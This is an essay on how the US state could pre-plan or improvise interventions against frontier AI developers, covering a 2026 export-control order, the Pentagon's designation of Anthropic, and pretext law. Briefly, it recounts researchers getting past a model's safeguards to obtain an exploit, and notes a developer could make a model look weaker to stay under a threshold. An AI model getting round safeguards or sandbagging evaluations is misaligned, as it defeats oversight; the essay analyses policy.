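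Legislators could require companies to publish every wording change they propose to a draft, with their reasons. Some engineers would then be less frank about the draft's flaws, and Congress needs their advice. A rule could do little to stop companies from changing how they talk about AI. Lichtenberg reports that Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has been warning technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized" and wants them to stop crediting AI for layoffs that have other causes. That might reduce public anger without any change to the models, and companies are entitled to try it.

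A developer that loses in Congress can go to court, where it may gain from delay even if it eventually loses the case. MetLife waited about 14 months for its first ruling. At the pace METR measured in November, AI time horizons would grow about fifteenfold in that time, so a hacking model at issue would be long out of date by the ruling. If a judge suspends the official's order while the case continues, the developer can sell the model for most of its useful life. Otherwise, it loses those sales even if the order was unlawful.

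Congress can shorten the wait for a final court ruling. The TikTok law sent all challenges to one appeals court, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the president signed the law. An AI law could also send challenges to one appeals court, set a tighter deadline, and keep emergency orders in force until the case was decided, but judges would then have to rule on technical evidence in a hurry. A fair law would also compensate a developer for lost sales if the court found an order unlawful, since American courts would rarely award that money unless a law provided for it.

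### Giving credit for safety

A trigger based only on capability would give developers little reason to spend money on safeguards. In the imagined case, the developer could spend heavily on guarding the weights and screening customers, and the model would still break into the practice network nine times out of ten. The developer could stay below the threshold only by building a weaker model or making this one look weaker.

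Removing a model's hacking ability would be a real improvement if the ability were hard to restore. An official could check by giving outside testers a copy of the model and, say, two weeks to train the ability back into it. If they succeeded cheaply, a thief could too, and the model's low score on a hacking test would be very weak evidence that a stolen copy was safe.

The law could take safeguards into account through a two-stage step-in clause, in which crossing the threshold first creates a duty to protect the model. A developer that met this duty might face only monthly inspections. This would bring back the arguments about safeguards that a simple test score was meant to avoid. That seems worthwhile, because otherwise the most careful and most careless labs would be treated the same.

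The official would still have to find out why a trigger had not been met. She could test each lab's best model without warning, whether or not it was for sale. If every model on the market failed the hacking test while several unreleased ones passed, the law would be keeping capable models off the market without stopping companies from building them. A cluster of companies with revenue or training runs just under a limit would be another bad sign, as it was with the banks.

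## Pre-agreed escalation compared with improvised seizure

A step-in law will change how developers behave only if they expect the state to act when a model meets the trigger and to hold back when it doesn't. If officials would never dare to take over a lab, the law gives developers no reason to protect model weights. If officials might take over any lab that annoyed them, being careful doesn't make a developer any safer from a takeover.

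Both promises are hard to keep because of what economists call time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains that the best policy to announce is often not the best one to carry out when the time comes. A government that wants to keep people off a flood plain can announce that it will never build a dam there. But once a town stands on the plain, a dam is better than a flood, and people who foresee this build there anyway. Conversely, a government promises inventors a patent monopoly to encourage them, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

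A lab whose model runs in thousands of hospitals is like the town, because shutting it down would now hurt patients. A lab that has just built something valuable is like the inventor, and its investors face the hold-up problem.

A threat is easier to believe if it comes in steps. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the bottom, by persuasion. If a company won't cooperate, they move up to warnings, then fines, and finally the loss of its license. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that mild measures work best when severe ones are also available. An inspector who can fine a factory, suspend its license or close it will often get a missing guard rail replaced just by asking. If she can only close the factory, the managers know she won't put 2,000 people out of work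 over a guard rail.

The pyramid suits a regulator that deals with the same companies for years and can respond to what they did last time. It works less well when a single new model can be dangerous. It also needs intermediate steps, and in June 2026 the US government had very few between voluntary testing at the bottom and, near the top, an order that took two models offline worldwide.

### What preparation changes

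Suppose a takeover would prevent 30 units of harm. An improvised takeover would itself cause 50 units, because officials would have to find an operator and argue about the price while engineers resigned. It can also cause harm that nobody expected, as the Dutch government found at Nexperia. A takeover with rehearsed staff and agreed contracts would cause only 20 units. The government would therefore end up 20 units worse off by improvising and 10 units better off by following its plan. A developer that can work this out will believe a threat of takeover only if the government has prepared for one.

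If the harm avoided is only 25, improvising still makes no sense, but a prepared takeover would gain the government 5. Preparation therefore gives the government a reason to act that it would otherwise lack whenever the harm lies between 20 and 50. Some of those takeovers would be mistakes. For example, if the government's figure of 20 leaves out an uncompensated loss of 10 to the owners, the true cost of preventing 25 of harm is 30.

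Whether preparation makes the state step in more often depends on whether developers can avoid the trigger. If a developer can avoid a takeover by spending money to protect its weights, it will probably do so, and the state will never have to carry out its threat. If the trigger is a capability that the developer can't remove without ruining the model, preparation will mostly lead to more takeovers.

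The law therefore also has to make it expensive for the government to step in without the trigger. If the government owed the developer 15 for stepping in when no model had met the threshold, a prepared takeover would cost it 35, which is more than it would gain by preventing harm of either 25 or 30.

### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, with the United States at war in Korea, its steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman had several lawful ways to respond. The Taft-Hartley Act let him seek an 80-day delay, but he had opposed that law from the start and refused to use it, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer (1952)*. He also chose not to ask Congress for a special law. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property, but the government considered the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved,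 and time-consuming". In Truman's defense, the union had already put off its strike for more than three months while a federal board looked for a settlement.

A few hours before the strike was due to begin on April 9, Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run the mills for the government. Managers kept collecting money and paying bills, and the order even let them pay dividends. The takeover was easy to carry out because the government replaced nobody and the workers were willing to stay.

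The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, relied on the president's inherent powers rather than any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. A federal judge rejected that argument and on April 30 ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. On May 3 the Supreme Court took the case and barred the government from changing wages while the case was pending. Talks at the White House had been going well, but the companies now had much less reason to settle because Sawyer could no longer grant the union a raise.

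In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on June 2, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had granted it. Congress could have authorized the seizure, but in 1947 it had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labor emergencies. The government gave the mills back after just under eight weeks. The workers then struck for 53 days and settled on roughly the terms their union had proposed four months earlier.

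The six justices in the majority disagreed on how much a president may do alone. Only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes.

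Under Jackson's scheme, a statute that let officials step in above a threshold would put a president who did so in the strongest legal position. If Congress also made that statute the only way to take over a developer, a president who acted below the threshold would be in the weakest. Drafters could therefore use one law to support both the state's threat to step in above the threshold and its promise not to do so below it.

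### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 relied on a statute, though Congress had not written it with AI models in mind. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) relays reports that Amazon's chief executive took this finding to the Treasury secretary.

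Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic now needed a license before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defenses, perhaps in a few weeks. David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Another official complained to Fox Business of "recklessness" and claimed the company had said its chief executive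 was unreachable at a wellness retreat.

A source close to Anthropic denied that there had been a retreat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the source says the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could produce the one working exploit from Amazon's report, and all eight could, including a small, older Anthropic model.

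Anthropic's account is much more specific, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but published no evidence, and Anthropic flatly denies the claim. Both sides may have been sincere. An official with a few hours to decide could reasonably fear that a worse bypass would follow a minor one. But a few competent testers could probably have determined over the weekend whether this bypass was minor.

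Commerce's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments normally review export license applications, but Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a license, and the requirement takes effect immediately.

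Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered people the rule is not aimed at, such as a Canadian accountant.

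A bigger legal difficulty is that people who use Fable never receive a copy of it. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as not being an export, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a rival could ask a model enough questions to train an imitation. It finds the reply weak because existing rules don't count a merely potential transfer of technology as a release. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible, since a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon.

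Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued, among other things, that Congress must clearly authorize such an important decision. The Supreme Court had used that principle in February to strike down President Trump's emergency tariffs.

By then the two sides were close to a deal. On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and agencies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

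In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

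### How planned action would have differed

Improvised seizure has less of a speed advantage than one might expect. An emergency order under ARI's blueprint would take effect within hours, as Truman's order and Lutnick's letter did. Rasser would give a new agency 72 hours to check a specific claim before imposing a temporary remedy. He thinks this is feasible because the agency would have tested the model before its release and would only have to compare the claim with those results. Three days is too long if thieves are copying the weights, but Fable had been on sale for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived.

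An improvised order takes longer to end than a pre-agreed one. Anthropic and Commerce needed 18 days to end theirs, partly because nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a fix. But a badly designed plan can also be slow. Officials who find it cumbersome may ignore it, as Truman did.

A specific statute would give the state much stronger legal authority. But weak authority restrains a long takeover far more than a short ban, because a short ban may end before a judge has considered the case. The steel companies got a final ruling in eight weeks, which is very fast for the Supreme Court, while the June order ended one week after the first lawsuit. An official who expects a dispute to last less than a month can therefore take considerable legal risks.

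Planned action is also much easier to predict. Anthropic had warned at Fable's launch that people would find ways around its safeguards, so it had no reason to think that a narrow workaround would take the model off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" with no agreed threshold. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part in voluntary testing. Developers know that the government may act against them, but not what would cause it to do so. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly settled the details of the voluntary scheme in early August and kept them secret.

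Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile. Commerce could make its policy more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown points out that it could publish a general control on models with stated technical features, so that every developer would know which models worried the government.

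The government gained bargaining power by being vague. Anthropic was losing sales every day and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the share sale. The company then made promises about future models that had nothing to do with fixing Fable. Some of these promises built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so they can't all be attributed entirely to the order. Under a pre-agreed right, Anthropic would have known exactly what it had to do to get Fable back and could have refused anything more. The state would have got less, but the company's other customers and investors could have relied on the result.

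Improvised seizure doesn't always favor the state, however. In 1952, the steel companies were the side that could wait once the Supreme Court had frozen wages.

A law with only a capability threshold would have fitted the June dispute badly. Everyone agreed that the underlying model was very good at hacking, but they disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards kept the public from using that ability. Under such a law, the official's right to step in would have begun when the model passed the capability test, before June 9. If she had then approved Fable with its safeguards, she would have needed another trigger to act when somebody got around them.

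Rasser's plan works better because it matches the remedy to the problem. A narrow bypass would call for a patch and closer monitoring. A dangerous ability with safeguards that people could get past would justify temporary restrictions and limited access. Fable fell into the milder category by Anthropic's account and the more serious one by Sacks's. Neither account justified cutting off every foreign user of both models. Rasser would also put the burden of proof on the government, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline for a written finding.

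### The case for improvising

There are good reasons to distrust a written plan. It may be badly out of date within a year. Developers can also build to just below a published threshold, which is harder to do when the state's power is vaguely defined. And officials may not use the plan in an emergency, just as Swiss officials did not use theirs for Credit Suisse.

Defenders of the June order could also argue that it worked, because within 18 days the government had a stronger filter on Fable and a promise of earlier access to future models, and no known attack had used the bypass. This argument is reasonable if the bypass was as serious as Sacks believed. If Anthropic was right, customers lost a useful product and got back one that refuses more harmless requests. The organizations that defend critical infrastructure lost Mythos for two weeks, which may have made them less safe.

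The James Madison Institute objects to planning for a different reason. It argues that a "regulatory choke point" created with good intentions will become a political tool for a later administration. It would prefer labs to share their most capable models voluntarily with government testers a few weeks before release. In the numerical example, this amounts to keeping the cost of a takeover at 50, so the state acts only against an enormous danger. People who fear the government more than they fear AI have good reason to want that.

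But a lack of preparation makes only some actions difficult. Taking over a lab without a plan is very hard, while banning its product may require only a letter. The institute's approach would protect developers from a takeover, the rarest and most severe step, but leave them exposed to orders like the one in June. When the government issued that order, it already had a voluntary testing scheme, which it had announced ten days earlier.

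Congress could answer much of the case for improvising by specifying the procedure in detail and the dangers only loosely. Rules about who checks the evidence, which court reviews an order and how long the order lasts will still make sense when the current hacking tests are useless. An emergency power could cover unlisted dangers, provided that it expired quickly and the official using it had to publish her reasons.

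### Binding a later government

Kydland and Prescott suggested making policy slow to change, for example by having Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. They allowed an exception for emergencies, which is a problem here because a government that wants to take over an AI lab will nearly always claim an emergency.

A statute is still harder to discard than an executive order. One Congress can't stop the next from repealing its laws, but repeal needs a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature. The statute would also have to close the other routes. If officials could still withdraw a model from sale with an export-control letter, they would have little reason to follow a slower procedure that ends in court. Congress could keep export controls for the transfer of weights abroad and forbid their use as a substitute for a domestic shutdown. ARI's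 whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would force legislators to update an old law, but it would also let a later Congress end the scheme by doing nothing.

The plan also needs money every year. Rasser estimates that the government's AI testing center has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year, according to Bullock, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. Fees from AI companies would avoid that vote, as bank fees do for the FDIC. Rasser prefers public money because he fears the industry would capture an agency it funded.

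Protecting an agency's funding doesn't ensure that its leaders will use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that a hostile Congress can't cut it off through the annual budget, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, declined the next payment.

A standing agency would help mainly by keeping the government prepared to step in. Bullock argues that the government can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months, so it has to start before the expertise is needed. Experienced staff would keep the cost of stepping in closer to 20 than to 50. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms to protect them from political pressure, but the Supreme Court made such protection less reliable in 2020, when it ruled that presidents may dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at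 will. A duty to publish written findings may be more durable, because a new agency head who ignored the findings would have to do so publicly.

Contracts can make the government pay for breaking a promise. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress changed the rules in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government was liable for breaking its contracts. A developer could similarly sign an agreement that fixed the trigger and entitled it to damages if the state stepped in when the trigger hadn't been met. Such damages are a practical way to create the payment of 15 in the earlier example, though they wouldn't stop a determined president from stepping in.

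Courts are much better at stopping a government than at making it act. A judge can lift an order unsupported by evidence, and can sometimes order an agency to make an overdue decision, but will rarely tell it what to decide. If a later president doesn't want to confront a popular AI company, a lawsuit is unlikely to force them to, and the long delay in enforcing the TikTok law suggests a clear statute may not either. An automatic freeze on releasing a model that meets the test would do more, because lifting it would require a public decision.

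## Use of a trigger as a political pretext

A government that has prepared to take over a dangerous AI developer could use the same powers against one it merely dislikes. It would need a pretext, a stated lawful reason that hides the real motive. The stated reason can be true. Suppose three labs have models that pass the hacking test, and the official takes over only the one whose chief executive has criticized the president. The test result is genuine, but it doesn't explain why the official chose that lab.

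Selective enforcement of this kind requires a real trigger. A vague trigger is easier to use as a pretext, because an official who may act on any "unacceptable risk" can find one at almost any company. If the evidence is secret, the company has nothing specific to rebut. The official may not have to issue an order. If she tells a lab privately that she is considering a takeover, the lab may change its product or stop criticizing the government, and a court will have no decision to review.

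### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block uses it objected to. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

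That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to a supplier holding a "veto power" over the military. This was a serious objection, because voters cannot remove a software company as they can a president.

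On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat was to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the second was to treat it as essential. A supplier can be both, since a military that depends on an unreliable supplier has good reason to worry. But either threat, if it worked, would remove the same two restrictions.

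Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, accusing the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense.

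The Pentagon wrote its risk analysis afterwards. In a four-page memo on Monday, March 2, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It went to a federal district court in San Francisco to challenge his use of a 2010 law on defense purchasing. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, found only one publicly reported use of either power before this dispute.

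### Two courts, two answers

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still win by proving it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had worried about a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Michael at first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might secretly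 tamper with a future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust".

She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before he acted. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

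The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had made no public statements. They pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic went public, which would be odd if it wanted to punish the company for speaking. Lin thought officials could have been trying to make a public example of Anthropic while quietly seeking a deal. The government also made a stronger argument, that a company with firm moral views about war might build them into its next model without telling the military, and tests might not reveal it.

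The D.C. Circuit had been more receptive to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

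The courts could reach different results partly because they applied different laws. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person". A judge can therefore apply the later law without deciding whether Anthropic is an enemy of the United States. Lin also reviewed more of the government's conduct, including Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in the statute. Because that ban went far beyond protecting military computers, it was much easier to infer that the government meant to punish Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a narrower exclusion that fitted the stated danger better.

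The judges also worried about different models. Lin emphasized that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it. Katsas said at the hearing that the AI the Pentagon would need in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". His concern is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. Excluding only Anthropic is therefore justified only if its refusal and criticism were good evidence that it might cheat. They seem to be weak evidence, since the company had stated its objections openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

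On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also warns of greater uncertainty for contractors, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported the company in court.

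### The law on pretext

The leading American case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had decided to add the question long before and had then looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court held that he had the power to ask the question and enough evidence to justify doing so. It still rejected his decision, by five votes to four, because his explanation was "contrived". The government could have tried again with its real reasons, but the deadline for printing the census forms left too little time.

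That ruling would help a lab only if the lab could show a similar mismatch between an official's explanation and conduct. An official may have political motives as well as a genuine reason. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted that a cabinet secretary may also favor a result before the formal review begins. The department in that case spent six weeks reconsidering its decision, whereas Michael produced his memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement.

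In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop working with it because of its views on guns. She allegedly told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use her regulatory power to coerce them into punishing its speech. The insurers had in fact broken insurance rules, but that did not excuse the alleged threat. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

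Judges are more cautious in national security cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the president's earlier calls for a ban on Muslims. Five justices considered it enough that the order gave a security reason and followed a review by several agencies. A government that prepares a careful record before it acts is therefore much harder to challenge successfully in court than one that first announces its decision on social media.

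Courts tend to review procedure more strictly than the security judgment. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and the unclassified evidence before labeling it a Chinese military company. But the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. A lab could win a similar ruling and still lose control of its model for months.

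### Yukos

Russia's destruction of the oil company Yukos shows how a state can use a genuine offense to take a company. Yukos had avoided tax by routing its sales through shell companies in low-tax regions. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had also funded opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the authorities then sent Yukos tax bills and fines totaling more than $24 billion. In December 2004, they auctioned its main oil-producing subsidiary. The only bidder was an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought a few days later. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006.

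In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare its defense, imposed some penalties retroactively and collected the tax debt with disproportionate speed. But the court accepted that much of the tax claim was legitimate. It also declined to find that Russia's real aim was to destroy the company, because it required very strong proof of a hidden motive. In 2014 the court awarded the shareholders about €1.9 billion.

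That same month, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the majority shareholders $50 billion. The arbitrators were willing to infer Russia's purpose from the pattern of its actions, which included an enormous bill for value-added tax on exports that would normally have been exempt. The authorities justified the bill by saying that the paperwork named the wrong company. The tribunal concluded that Russia had mainly wanted to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. The $50 billion was the amount left after a 25% reduction for the company's own tax abuses. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025 and still has not paid.

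A lab with a dangerous model could be in much the same position as Yukos. If the state could point to a real threshold and a real test result, judges who required direct proof of a bad motive would probably uphold the takeover, but judges who also considered how the state had treated the lab's rivals might not.

### Testing the safeguards

Publishing criteria in advance stops an official from choosing a target first and inventing the rule afterwards, and it need not delay an emergency response. But the 2010 law contained a definition and a list of required steps, and Hegseth went ahead anyway. A government can also write a criterion that only one lab meets, or use a vaguer power, as the government did with export controls in June.

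An independent technical finding would stop false claims about what a system can do. Engineers who knew the Pentagon's installation would probably have needed only a day to disprove Michael's warning about a remote shutdown. Testing a model might take a few days if the testers know it, and longer if they don't. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract. A government could defeat this safeguard by appointing friendly testers. It could also avoid technical claims and cite distrust of the lab, which no test can measure. Congress could prevent that second tactic by requiring officials who cite distrust to show evidence of something the lab has done, such as hiding a test result.

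A rule requiring equal application is the most direct safeguard against selective enforcement. If the official steps in at one lab, she would have to test comparable models from the others and either treat them the same way or publish her reasons for not doing so. To avoid delay, she could act on the first result and test the rest within 30 days. But one lab is often ahead, so a government could still single it out by setting a threshold that only that lab has passed. It could also issue identical orders to three labs and then exempt two, so the law would have to cover exemptions as well as orders.

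Requiring a court order before a takeover forces officials to state their case to a judge who can refuse. Michael dropped his claim about shutting off Claude only after Anthropic challenged it in court. A judge on call could hear an urgent request within hours, but a proper hearing takes longer. Lin took 17 days to suspend the Pentagon's measures, and the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to issue its final ruling.

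A court is a weaker check if it hears only the government's side. The secret court that reviews American surveillance requests rejected 12 of almost 34,000 in its first 33 years, although officials often revised or withdrew weak requests first. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue the lab's side even if its executives couldn't see the evidence. The court would also need a workable standard. Anthropic's leaked bill would require proof of an imminent catastrophe, and officials acting in good faith might be unable to provide it.

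Automatic expiry limits how long an abuse can last unless the government renews its control. The Pentagon's designation had no end date. Expiry does not delay the initial intervention, but officials may have to spend time defending a renewal during a crisis. They can also make renewal routine, as presidents have with the national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence and a new court order. Even then, a short takeover could do lasting damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the Pentagon's measures, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

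None of these five safeguards would stop an official from threatening a lab in private. Congress could require officials to record any conversation in which they mention the takeover power, and let a lab cancel promises it made under an improper threat. These rules would still have to let officials warn a lab that it was close to a threshold. A lab might also be too frightened to complain, and an official could hint at a takeover informally without leaving a record.

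### When safeguards get in the way

Safeguards also slow officials who are acting honestly. Suppose takeovers on a pretext each do 40 units of harm, and the safeguards stop four out of five. They also delay each genuine takeover by three days, which does 10 units of harm on average. If 25 out of 100 attempted takeovers are pretexts, the safeguards stop 20 of them, preventing 800 units of harm, and delay 75 genuine takeovers, causing 750, so they are barely worth having. If only 10 are pretexts, the safeguards prevent 320 units of harm and cause 900.

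The balance changes if the official can impose an immediate freeze while the safeguards operate. For 72 hours, she could disconnect the weights from the internet and put guards on the data center, but she could not copy the model, use it or replace the managers. If a freeze reduces the harm from delay from 10 to 1, the safeguards are well worth having even when only 10 attempts in 100 are pretexts, because they prevent 320 units of harm and cause 90. A government acting on a pretext would gain little from a freeze, though it could still hurt a lab by freezing its main product during a share sale.

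In some emergencies, a freeze would not be enough. Hospitals might urgently need the hacking model to find a flaw that criminals were already exploiting, and the lab's managers might refuse to help. The official would then need to get a judge's permission within hours to run the model for that one purpose.

Officials can also fail to act because they expect a judge to refuse. In August 2001, FBI agents in Minneapolis had Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking, detained on an immigration charge. They wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters doubted that the evidence was strong enough for a warrant from the secret surveillance court and never applied for one. Agents searched the laptop only after the September 11 attacks, which an earlier search might not have prevented. An AI law could reduce the risk of such inaction by letting the technical staff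 who find a danger take it to the judge on call without approval from their superiors.
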